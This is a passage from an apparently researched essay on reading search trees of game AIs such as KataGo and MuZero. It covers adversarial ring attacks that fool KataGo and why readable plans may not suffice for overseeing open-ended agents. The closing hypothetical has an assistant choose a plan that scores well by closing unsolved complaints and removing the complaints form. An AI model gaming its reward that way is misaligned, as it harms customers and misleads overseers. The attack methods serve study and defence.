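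A network that calculates move by move would probably also use deeper layers for longer mates. Litman found that when Maia-3 imitated stronger players, the computation behind a puzzle's solution moved deeper relative to the computation behind the best other move. The difference was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. This is weak evidence against step-by-step calculation, because Maia-3 imitates human players and Litman measured how depth changed with rating rather than depth itself.

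### An unexpanded leaf

The search tree omits the network's look-ahead whether the network calculates or recognises patterns, so the difference matters less to someone reading the tree. The look-ahead happens while the network evaluates the position if it calculates, but much of it happened earlier, in the searches that trained the network, if it recognises patterns.

Suppose a search stops at the position just before the knight sacrifice. In the tree, that position is a leaf with one value, a prior for each legal move, and nothing below it. The prior for the knight move may still depend on the rook's mate on h4, which comes two plies after the knight move and isn't in the tree. The leaf value may depend on that mate too, since the policy and value heads share a network body, but these experiments measured only the policy head's output.

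The network's evaluation of a position may also have accounted for a reply that the search never visited. The tree therefore shows how far the search went along a line, but not how many plies of look-ahead went into the network's evaluation at the end of that line.

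## When the tree rests on wrong evaluations

However much look-ahead goes into a leaf value, the value can be wrong, and the search averages a wrong value into the tree just as it does a right one. Silver and colleagues expected such errors to cancel out across a large subtree. That depends on whether the errors at different leaves are independent. Suppose each leaf value misses the truth by an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors at any two leaves have correlation ρ. The average over n leaves then has an error with a standard deviation of

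σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the errors in the leaf evaluations have a standard deviation σ of 0.2 and are independent (ρ = 0), the average evaluation is typically off by 0.02 after 100 leaves and by 0.002 after 10,000. If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.25, the average is typically off by 0.101 after 100 leaves and still by 0.100 after 10,000, because more search removes only the independent part of the error.

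The leaf positions below a move have most of their stones in common, so if the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, its values for nearly every leaf where the group survives are too high by a similar amount.

In an invented Go position, one move saves an endangered group and wins, while another takes a few points elsewhere and loses the group and the game. The network rates the group as safe either way. After 10,000 visits with c at 1.1, the PUCT rule gives roughly this record:

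| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take points elsewhere | 0.90 | 9,640 | +0.96 | Loss |
| Save the group | 0.10 | 360 | +0.94 | Win |

The search examined both moves and confirmed the policy head's preference. The tree records this search accurately, but the evaluations that led to the move are wrong. Only the last column shows the error, and no saved tree contains that column.

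The search can correct itself if a line reaches the capture, because the stones are then gone and the network no longer misjudges them. Until then, the network rates the opponent's capturing moves as no better than its other moves, so the search divides its visits among all of the opponent's moves roughly in proportion to their priors. If the capture takes four moves by the opponent and each gets 5 percent of the visits to the position before it, about one visit in 160,000 reaches the capture, or one in 100 million if each gets 1 percent.

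### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) produced this kind of failure on purpose by training an adversary, a Go program trained only to beat one fixed KataGo network. It started from random parameters and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. Its search used KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies, so the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network but didn't need its parameters.

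Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then repeated the training against the patched program and got a much more serious attack.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. These points are called liberties. The adversary places a small group that looks dead and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. These are its results against KataGo without the passing rule:

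| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is already superhuman at 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. The adversary is a poor player that loses to amateurs and ranked at about novice level on a public Go server.

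Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network can't detect when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Nobody has confirmed this mechanism, but the ring shape clearly matters. When the researchers broke a ring by changing the colour of a single stone, the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically, even though the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same. KataGo's program counts liberties separately and gives the counts to the network as input, so the fault probably lies in how the network uses them.

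People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

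### High estimates until the capture

Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent. At move 20 the adversary began the small group that KataGo's ring of stones would later enclose, and at move 74 it began to surround KataGo's stones. KataGo could have saved them with a simple move at any time until move 189. After that they could not be saved, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

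In most of the games KataGo lost, its value network put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues plot these estimates but don't show the search trees, so any account of what the trees contained is a reconstruction.

Shortly before move 189, the root would have shown a nearly certain win, and the principal variation would probably have consisted of sensible moves elsewhere on the board. The saving move might also have had some visits and an equally high winrate, so comparing it with the first move of the principal variation would not have revealed the problem. Forcing extra visits on the saving move would have shown only that it also appeared to win.

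In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. An inspector who saved the estimate at every move could treat such swings as a warning, though perhaps one that came too late to save the stones. Looking at the board would have helped more. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can defend against the ring attacks practically every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

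### How far more search helps

With unlimited search KataGo would evaluate every move correctly, so it is reasonable to ask whether it simply searched too little. Wang and colleagues took ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. They then increased the search and checked whether KataGo ranked a winning move first:

| Visits | 1,600 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
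|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved, out of 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

This is a real improvement for a practical amount of compute. But the positions came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final version trained against up to 131,072 visits and learned to set deeper traps. In samples of 25 games, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the early version. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

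Search therefore helps most against an adversary that didn't prepare for it. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues use the amount of extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. KataGo needs more extra search than that to beat the strongest adversaries, so additional visits help it less against them than in ordinary play.

### Attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022. They started 0.08 percent of the self-play games from hand-picked ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning against KataGo when KataGo used search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

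Tseng and colleagues tested later networks from the same training run and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, because Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. They then trained new attacks against each defended program.

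| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | New ring attack | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| More attack positions in training, to May 2024 | New ring attack | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
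| Nine rounds of attack and defence | "Atari" ring attack | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Ring attack trained on the transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing. In the "atari" attack, the adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. More search helped most against this attack, which nearly disappeared with eight times as many visits.

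Each kind of training worked well against the attacks it included. After KataGo's developers added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to its training, the ring attack's success rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift attack's at 512 visits fell from 91 percent to zero. The defences failed against new variants, even though people find these about as easy to answer as the original attacks. The nine rounds of training also weakened ordinary play. The original KataGo beat the retrained version in 66 percent of games when both had 4,096 visits.

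The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the flaw. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having trained against that network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgments. They also cite ResTNet, a 2024 network that combines convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a similar convolutional network but remained vulnerable.

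These results don't show whether the current KataGo still has the flaw. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing networks with a larger design that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test those.

### Stray stones and locked positions

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for errors by editing positions instead of playing games. They added one or two stones that changed neither the best move nor the likely winner. An edit succeeded if it made KataGo's estimated chance of winning wrong by at least 50 percentage points, or if KataGo switched to a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least that much. The table gives the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games that had at least one position where an edit succeeded.

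| KataGo's simulations | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate misled | 100% | 95% | 95% | 89% | 58% |
| Move misled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

The paper's abstract gives 58 percent for misled moves at 50 simulations, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to the estimates.

These failures don't all come from wrong leaf values. In the paper's main example, two stray stones lower the prior of a capturing move so far that 50 simulations, a very small search, never show how good it is. This is an omission of the kind described earlier. Wang and colleagues object that the positions are unrealistic because the network's input includes recent moves, and the edited history implies that KataGo had just chosen a strange one. Lan and colleagues found that the network relied too heavily on the last move. When they averaged its priors over two orderings of the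 recent moves, one-stone attacks on its choice of move, without search, succeeded 58 percent of the time, down from 84 percent.

Search also made the remaining mistakes harder for people to recognise. Amateur players could confirm every sampled blunder by a network without search, but only 70 percent of those by an agent that searched.

Fortresses are a natural example in chess, and they can mislead even a very deep search by Stockfish. In a game from April 2025, Leela gave up its queen against Stockfish on move 47 to set up a fortress. The Spectator Australia reports that people could easily recognise the fortress while Stockfish could not, and the game ended in a draw after 132 moves. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another fortress that Stockfish scores as winning until its search reaches a draw under the 50-move rule, which applies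 after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Every leaf before that point is scored with the same false advantage.

Stockfish chooses the best leaf value instead of averaging them, but neither method helps if every available leaf is wrong in the same way. The examples are weaker evidence about AlphaZero-style engines, since Leela handled the 2025 position correctly. According to the LessWrong post, Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it holds up in test games, and detecting fortresses hasn't been worth the extra complexity because they are so rare.

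### What would have caught the error

A second evaluator helps if its errors differ from the first one's. Leela and Stockfish disagreed about the fortress, so anyone who ran both would have been alerted. Agreement between engines is less reassuring in Go. An adversary trained to beat KataGo won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without further training, so those engines share at least part of the flaw.

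The adversary's own value head is a better check on KataGo's evaluations. In the passing attack, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent after its last move, although it won only 1.2 percent of the games. The adversary predicted that it would win 98.6 percent of them, and it won 98.8 percent. But it had trained on exactly these games, so this kind of evaluator is available only after someone has found the weakness.

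Lan and colleagues judged the edited positions with a stronger KataGo search, which could make the same mistake as the agent under test. They therefore also made it evaluate the position after the move that was best before the edit. In a ring position, an inspector would instead have to force the opponent's capturing moves, perhaps eight moves deep, and would already need to suspect the ring.

Playing a position out to the end tests its evaluation against an actual result. This works well for some fortresses. Datta's *CHESS#1244* describes a locked position, composed by the physicist Roger Penrose, that engines score as lost for White. Yet an engine playing White holds the draw easily, which contradicts the score. In Go, having KataGo play both sides might not reveal that a ring of stones can be captured, because the side that should attack the ring may also rate it as safe, so the test needs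 an opponent that can capture it.

Training an adversary can expose wrong evaluations. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts had used it, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones before their adversary did. They estimate that training the adversary took 14 percent as much computing power as training the network it beat. Some later attacks on defended networks took 5 or 6 percent.

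A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the KataGo versions they had trained on, which made those versions look robust. The adversary from round nine, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions, even when they had large search budgets.

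## Search trees built from a learned model of the world

KataGo's network misjudged the ring, but every node in its search tree was a real Go position. The program computed each one from the rules, so an inspector could set it up on a board and see the danger. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, searches without being given the rules. It learns its own model of how moves change a game, and each node of its tree is an array of numbers rather than a board position.

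### Three functions in place of the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide MuZero's network into three functions:

s⁰ = h(observations)

(rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

(**p**ᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ)

The representation function h encodes what the agent has observed, such as recent board positions or video-game screens, as a hidden state s⁰, which becomes the root of the tree. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a move a, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward r. The prediction function f outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's two heads do, but its input is a hidden state instead of a board. The superscript k is the number of imagined moves since the root.

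A simulation runs much as it does in AlphaZero, except that when the program reaches a move it hasn't tried, it calls g once to produce a new hidden state and f once to get that state's priors and value. In games that award points along the way, it adds the predicted rewards to the value it passes back up the path. The saved tree therefore still has a visit count, a prior and an average value for every move, and a reader can still find the principal variation or see that the searched values overruled a prior. The differences lie in what AlphaZero took from the rules:

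| Part of the search | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a move | The rules give the next position | g predicts the next hidden state |
| Illegal moves | The program removes them at every node | The program removes them only at the root |
| End of the game | The search stops and the rules give the score | The search can continue, and f estimates the value |

No leaf in MuZero's tree has an exact score, so even a forced checkmate appears only as a confident estimate. The principal variation can also contain an illegal move, although the policy network learns to give such moves low prior probabilities because they never occur in its training games.

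In chess or Go, a reader can restore the missing boards by playing the tree's moves from the actual position. This makes a line easy to follow, but the value next to each board still comes from the hidden state. If the hidden state produced by g no longer reflected a capture made three moves earlier, the reader would see the correct board beside a value computed for a different situation. For a task without known rules or a simulator, the reader could not reconstruct the missing states this way.

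A hidden state may also contain more than the position. In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero with a smaller network (16 blocks of layers instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that MuZero may store partial calculations in its hidden states and continue them with each application of g. If so, reaching the same position through different move orders could produce different hidden states and different values.

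### Value equivalence

To train MuZero, the program takes a stretch of a past game, encodes its first observation, and applies g to the moves that followed. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened:

l = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

The training loss is summed over the starting position and the next five steps. The policy target is again each move's share of the visits in a search, and the value target in board games is the final result. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the real position, and Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the internal state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it".

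Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this kind of training a theoretical basis. For a policy π and a value function v, a model predicts the value of a state s one step ahead, a calculation known as a Bellman update:

(T v)(s) = Σ π(a|s) · [r(s,a) + γ · Σ p(s′|s,a) · v(s′)]

The outer sum covers the possible actions, and the inner one covers the next states s′, weighted by the probability p that the model gives them. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and value function.

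Suppose a robot needs to reach a charger. A corridor leads to a red room three steps from the charger, and a blue room elsewhere is also three steps from it. If the robot's model wrongly predicts that the corridor leads to the blue room, the model still assigns the corridor the correct value, so the robot makes the right choice. The error matters only if the robot later needs something from the red room. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that requiring a model to be right for more policies and value functions rules out more of the wrong models, until only the true one remains.

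MuZero trains only on its own play and its own values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a smoothness assumption, minimising a version of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the policy that generated the games. But *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses in this family, as normally used, don't always recover the correct model and value function.

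MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go. In Go, searches of up to ten seconds worked as well with its learned model as with AlphaZero's perfect model, although MuZero had trained on searches of a tenth of a second. More search helped much less in Atari video games, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move.

### Two routes to the same moment

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, studied a task small enough to draw. In MountainCar, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Its position and velocity describe the situation completely, and the researchers gave MuZero hidden states of only four numbers.

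The trained encoder largely recovered the map of positions and velocities, although it was not trained to do so. But it stretched and folded the map so that states the car could quickly move between were close together, which in this task also grouped states of similar value.

The researchers then encoded every real observation from one successful run with h, and separately encoded only the first observation and used g to predict the rest. The two sequences of states should describe the same moments, but they diverged, and the predicted states occupied a different region from the encoded ones. The researchers saw this repeatedly in other experiments. This makes the tree harder to interpret, because g produces every node below the root, and a probe fitted to encoded observations may not work on any of them.

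They tried two additions to the training loss. One penalised the distance between predicted and encoded states, and the other required a decoder to reconstruct the observation from the predicted state. Both brought the paths closer together and sped up learning in MountainCar, but neither helped in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* says only that the mismatch between predicted and encoded states could make planning unstable, but *UniZero* (2024) cites it as saying that the mismatch does. The evidence in the earlier paper is mixed. When the agent saw the real situation only once every ten steps, all versions of it, including plain MuZero, still solved MountainCar. A predicted state can evidently guide the agent well without resembling the encoded one.

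### Actions the agent would not take

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model's predictions directly by comparing the rewards it predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the real game gave. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

The model's predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead, but errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own behaviour. The researchers also evaluated the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be.

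To see how this affects planning, they replaced the policy network's priors with equal ones and the value network with random playouts inside the model. This search failed completely with the learned model in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, though far less well than with the true rules. Restoring the policy network's priors in Cart Pole reduced the prediction errors along the searched lines. In MuZero, the priors therefore also keep the search where the model is accurate.

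Using a learned model weakens the tests that earlier sections proposed for AlphaZero. If a reader forces AlphaZero to search a neglected move, the rules of the game determine the resulting position, though the value network may misjudge it. The same test in MuZero forces the search into positions where its model is least reliable, so a poor result could mean that the move is bad or that g predicted its consequences wrongly. People usually ask why the agent rejected the move they would have played, and the tree is likely to be least accurate about moves the agent rarely plays.

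He and colleagues didn't test board games, and they caution that their findings may not apply to agents trained with additional losses. Their random playouts also rely more heavily on the model than MuZero's normal search, which stops at a leaf and uses the value network to evaluate it.

### Boards decoded from the tree

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. They used five games and compared each agent with one trained without a decoder:

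| Game | With decoder | Without decoder | Effect of very large searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9×9 board (Elo) | 1,089 | 1,000 | Stronger play |
| Gomoku (Elo) | 1,049 | 1,000 | Stronger play |
| Breakout (points) | 359 | 383 | Weaker play |
| Ms. Pac-Man (points) | 4,529 | 3,733 | Weaker play |
| Pong (points) | 19.7 | 20.1 | No change |

The decoder didn't clearly harm play. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had found the same with a similar loss, and that loss also made the model more faithful to the game.

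In the board games, the decoded stones were accurate for familiar positions and stayed accurate for a few imagined moves, but were blurred after 20. Positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer met, decoded less well even before any imagined moves. In the Atari games, the decoded trajectories stayed close to the real ones when g predicted five steps ahead, as in training, but drifted away when it predicted further.

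One decoded Gomoku tree contained nodes where a player had put a stone on an occupied point, and others where play continued after Black had made five in a row. The decoded boards at these nodes were blurry, but the values stayed close to the true result for about ten moves after the end of the game, so such nodes distorted the averages only slightly.

The researchers also offer a reason why MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. They compared values from predicted states with values from the encoded real positions. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps gave much smaller errors than using single values, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. In Pong, averaging made almost no difference, because the errors tended to go in the same direction.

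But they measured these errors along the moves of games the agent had played, where He and colleagues' results suggest the model is most accurate. The comparison also treats the network's value for the real position as correct, so an error like KataGo's misjudgment of the ring would affect both values and wouldn't be counted. The agents were small too, with two or three blocks of layers and at most 18 simulations per move in training, so the figures may not carry over to DeepMind's MuZero.

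### Whether a decoder makes the tree readable

A decoder can fill in the missing boards by showing a reader a position at every node. But f and g work on the hidden state and never receive the decoded board, and they may use different parts of that state than the decoder does.

Imagine a hidden state with two numbers, u and w. In ordinary positions, both equal 1 if a certain black stone is on the board and 0 if it isn't. The value depends on u, while the decoder uses w:

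| u | w | Decoded board | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stone | +0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | No stone | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | No stone | +0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | Stone | −0.20 |

In the first two rows the decoded board matches the value, and comparing decoded boards with real ones would never reveal that the planner doesn't use w. The last two rows, where the decoded board would be misleading, could arise in an unfamiliar position or after many imagined moves. Training the decoder together with the agent puts the information into the hidden state, but f may still not use it. Joint training also produces a different agent, whose decoded boards may not describe the original agent.

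A decoder can also miss information that the hidden state contains. Guei and colleagues' decoder failed to draw the ball in Breakout, even from real screens, yet the agent scored 359 points, which would be very hard without tracking the ball. The hidden state probably contained the ball's position, and the decoder missed it because the ball covers so few pixels.

More recent work on other world models supports the distinction between what a hidden state contains and what a planner uses. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, compared four versions of a model for pushing a T-shaped block to a target. Their planner chose the actions whose predicted final state was closest to the goal's hidden state. Linear probes read the relevant information about equally well from all four versions (scores differed by at most 0.03), but success rates ranged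 from 49 to 93 percent. In some versions, distance to the goal's hidden state was a poor guide to which plan was better.

A planner may not need its learned predictions. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) replaced a planner's trained predictor with an untrained one and changed nothing else. The planner still closed a door in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 28 before. A decoder could have drawn a convincing future for each plan, even though the task didn't require an accurate one. In a harder condition with disturbed images and a newer encoder, the same replacement reduced successes from 28 to 0, so the planner did depend on the learned predictions there.

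Some researchers use decoders only as a check. *LePlanner* (2026) describes its decoder as strictly diagnostic and states that no action depends on it. A blurred board is a sign that the state is unfamiliar, and in a game with known rules, a reader can compare the decoded board with the one the moves actually produce. A mismatch is a good reason to distrust the node, but a match is a weaker reason to trust it, as the example with u and w illustrates.

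### Evidence that the decoded content matters

To show that a decoded stone affects MuZero's choice, researchers would have to change the stone in the hidden state and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a Gomoku node decodes to a board where a white stone blocks Black's row of four. Researchers could find the smallest change to the hidden state that removes this stone from the decoded board, then rerun the search below the node. If the planner uses the stone, Black's winning move should gain a high prior, the value should rise, and visits at the root should shift towards the line through this node. Removing the stone from the real board should have matching effects. As a control, edits of the same size that leave the decoded board unchanged should have much less effect.

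A failed edit would be hard to interpret. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested edits on three other world models by changing a hidden state once, letting the model continue by itself, and measuring whether its later predictions improved. Replacing the state's activations with those computed from the real observation improved predictions over the next eight steps in all nine combinations of model and task. Ten methods that estimated the correction instead, some of them using probes, mostly had small or inconsistent effects. An edit can therefore fail because it was badly made, even if the model uses the information.

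Researchers should therefore first replace the node's whole hidden state with one from a board without the stone. They should produce it by applying g to the same moves, because encoded and predicted states may lie in different regions of the hidden-state space. If this changes the choice but the smaller edit doesn't, either the smaller edit was poor or the planner relies on something the decoder doesn't show. More edits, made in different ways, could help show which explanation is right.

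*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the Sokoban study described earlier, similarly found plans with probes, then altered them and showed that the agent's behaviour changed. None of the three studies of MuZero's hidden states made such an edit. If such edits succeeded across many positions and features, a reader could treat the decoded boards much like the real boards in AlphaZero's tree, but would still have to work out why the network gave each one its value.

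## Whether readable search in board games is a guide to overseeing open-ended agents

Some researchers want AI agents that act in the open world to plan roughly as AlphaZero does, by predicting where several courses of action would lead and picking the best. If such an agent saved its plans, an overseer (a person or program that checks what the agent does) could read them, perhaps before it acted. The hope that this would make the agent safe to use depends on five claims:

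1. The plan the overseer reads is the one that caused the action.
2. Its steps describe situations the overseer can recognise.
3. The overseer can list the options, and so can notice if the agent left one out.
4. The goal is fixed and known, so a leaf value is a forecast of something people can check.
5. When the agent is wrong, the results show it.

AlphaZero's chess comes close to satisfying all five. The best-known plan for a similar agent outside games is Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which proposes an agent made of separate modules. One module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions. A cost module turns each state into a single number, the agent's "discomfort", and an actor module searches for the series of actions with the lowest predicted cost.

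LeCun has argued that such an agent would be controllable and steerable because its cost functions determine how it behaves. The design also helps an overseer by separating the agent's predictions from its evaluation of them. She can check whether a plan would have the predicted consequences, and then whether those consequences are good.

### From the plan to the action

AlphaZero's saved search tree determines its move, and a planner in the open world could work the same way. It would carry out the plan with the best predicted score, and the saved scores would show why it chose that plan.

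A chess move leaves nothing further to decide, but a step in an open-ended agent's plan, such as "write to the customers who are waiting", leaves nearly all of the message for another component to decide. If that component is a neural network, it could offer a refund or threaten to close an account, and neither would appear in the plan.

The agent may also act without planning. In slides for an April colloquium, LeCun (2022) describes a fast mode in which a policy module chooses an action directly from what the agent perceives. The planner's choices can serve as training examples for this module, much as AlphaZero's searches train its policy head. But AlphaZero searches before every move in a match. An agent that skipped planning wherever it had enough practice would produce plans only for unfamiliar tasks. Those are probably the tasks where an overseer is most useful, but the agent's behavior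 on familiar tasks would come from old plans that may not have been saved.

### Steps the overseer can recognise

Each node in AlphaZero's tree is a complete chess position, whereas in LeCun's design, as in MuZero, each node would be a learned representation. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* compares the world model to a simulator of whatever part of the world matters to the task, and says it must represent several possible futures. A driver approaching a junction, for example, may slow down in case another car fails to stop. An overseer would therefore need to decode a range of learned representations after each action, with no rules to check the results against.

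In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) prefer a world model that people can read. Their designs have three parts. The world model predicts the effects of the agent's actions, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the agent meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide. Trained simulators that nobody can read rank near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proven to follow from the laws of physics rank higher still.

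Engineers already write readable models for aircraft controllers, where they know the operating conditions. People are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both interpretable and highly accurate, partly because such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose that the model instead specify a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and that a plan be acceptable for all of them. For example, a customer who receives a message might answer at once, answer after a week, complain to a regulator or never answer. An overseer can easily read such a list, but fewer plans will pass as it grows, and it still doesn't cover behaviour that nobody thought of.

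Errors in the model also build up over a long plan. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 1 percent, this guarantees 90 percent for a plan of 10 steps and 61 percent for a plan of 50. AlphaZero's search has an ε of zero because the rules of chess determine every next position exactly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim but describes them as still challenging to build.

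### Options that leave no trace

AlphaZero's tree lists every legal move at the root, even those the search never tried. An assistant writing a 100-word message from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages. No planner can list them all, so some component has to propose a handful of candidates. If it doesn't propose an option, the record won't show that the option existed.

The overseer can then notice an omission only if she thinks of the missing option herself. She could make the agent always include a few standard candidates, such as doing nothing or asking a person for advice. She could also add her own plan for the agent to score, much as a KataGo user can force a search of a particular move.

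An overseer who only wants to know whether a plan is acceptable doesn't need to see the alternatives, as she would if she were asking why a chess engine didn't sacrifice its bishop. To be sure that an assistant won't delete a database, she needs only the plan it is about to carry out. The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose addresses this narrower question, but the answer still depends on the world model including every consequence that matters. A plan may look harmless because the model left out one person's response, and the overseer has no complete list of possible replies to check it against, as a chess player does.

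### A goal that no rules define

A leaf value in AlphaZero's tree may be wrong, but it forecasts a result that the rules define and that people can check.

In the open world, the score at the end of a plan may stand for something much vaguer. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human ratings to predict how much people will approve of an outcome. The error in such a score has two parts:

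score − real worth = (score − rating the outcome would get) + (rating the outcome would get − real worth)

The first bracket is an ordinary forecasting error, which AlphaZero also makes. The second bracket is zero in chess, because a checkmate wins the game regardless of anyone's opinion. It can be large when the target is human approval, and improving the agent's forecasts does not reduce it.

### Two plans for clearing a backlog

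Suppose a company asks its assistant to clear a backlog of 1,000 customer complaints by Friday. The assistant compares two plans. Plan A answers the complaints in order of age. Plan B answers the 250 easiest, closes another 690 because the customer hasn't written for two days, and replaces the online complaints form with a link to the help pages. The reward model was trained on managers' ratings of past weeks, which they based on a dashboard showing the number of open cases and new complaints.

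| By Friday | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 700 | 250 |
| Cases still open | 300 | 60 |
| New complaints | 120 | 20 |
| Score | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The assistant chooses plan B. The overseer can read every step of the plan and its forecasts of open cases and new complaints, which are correct. The plan doesn't include the number of problems solved, because the company doesn't record it and the world model never learned to predict it.

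She can read all of this and still not know why plan B scored 0.95, because the score is compatible with several explanations. Many support desks close cases when the customer stops replying, and a link to the help pages might well solve some problems. The managers may also have liked seeing easy questions answered quickly.

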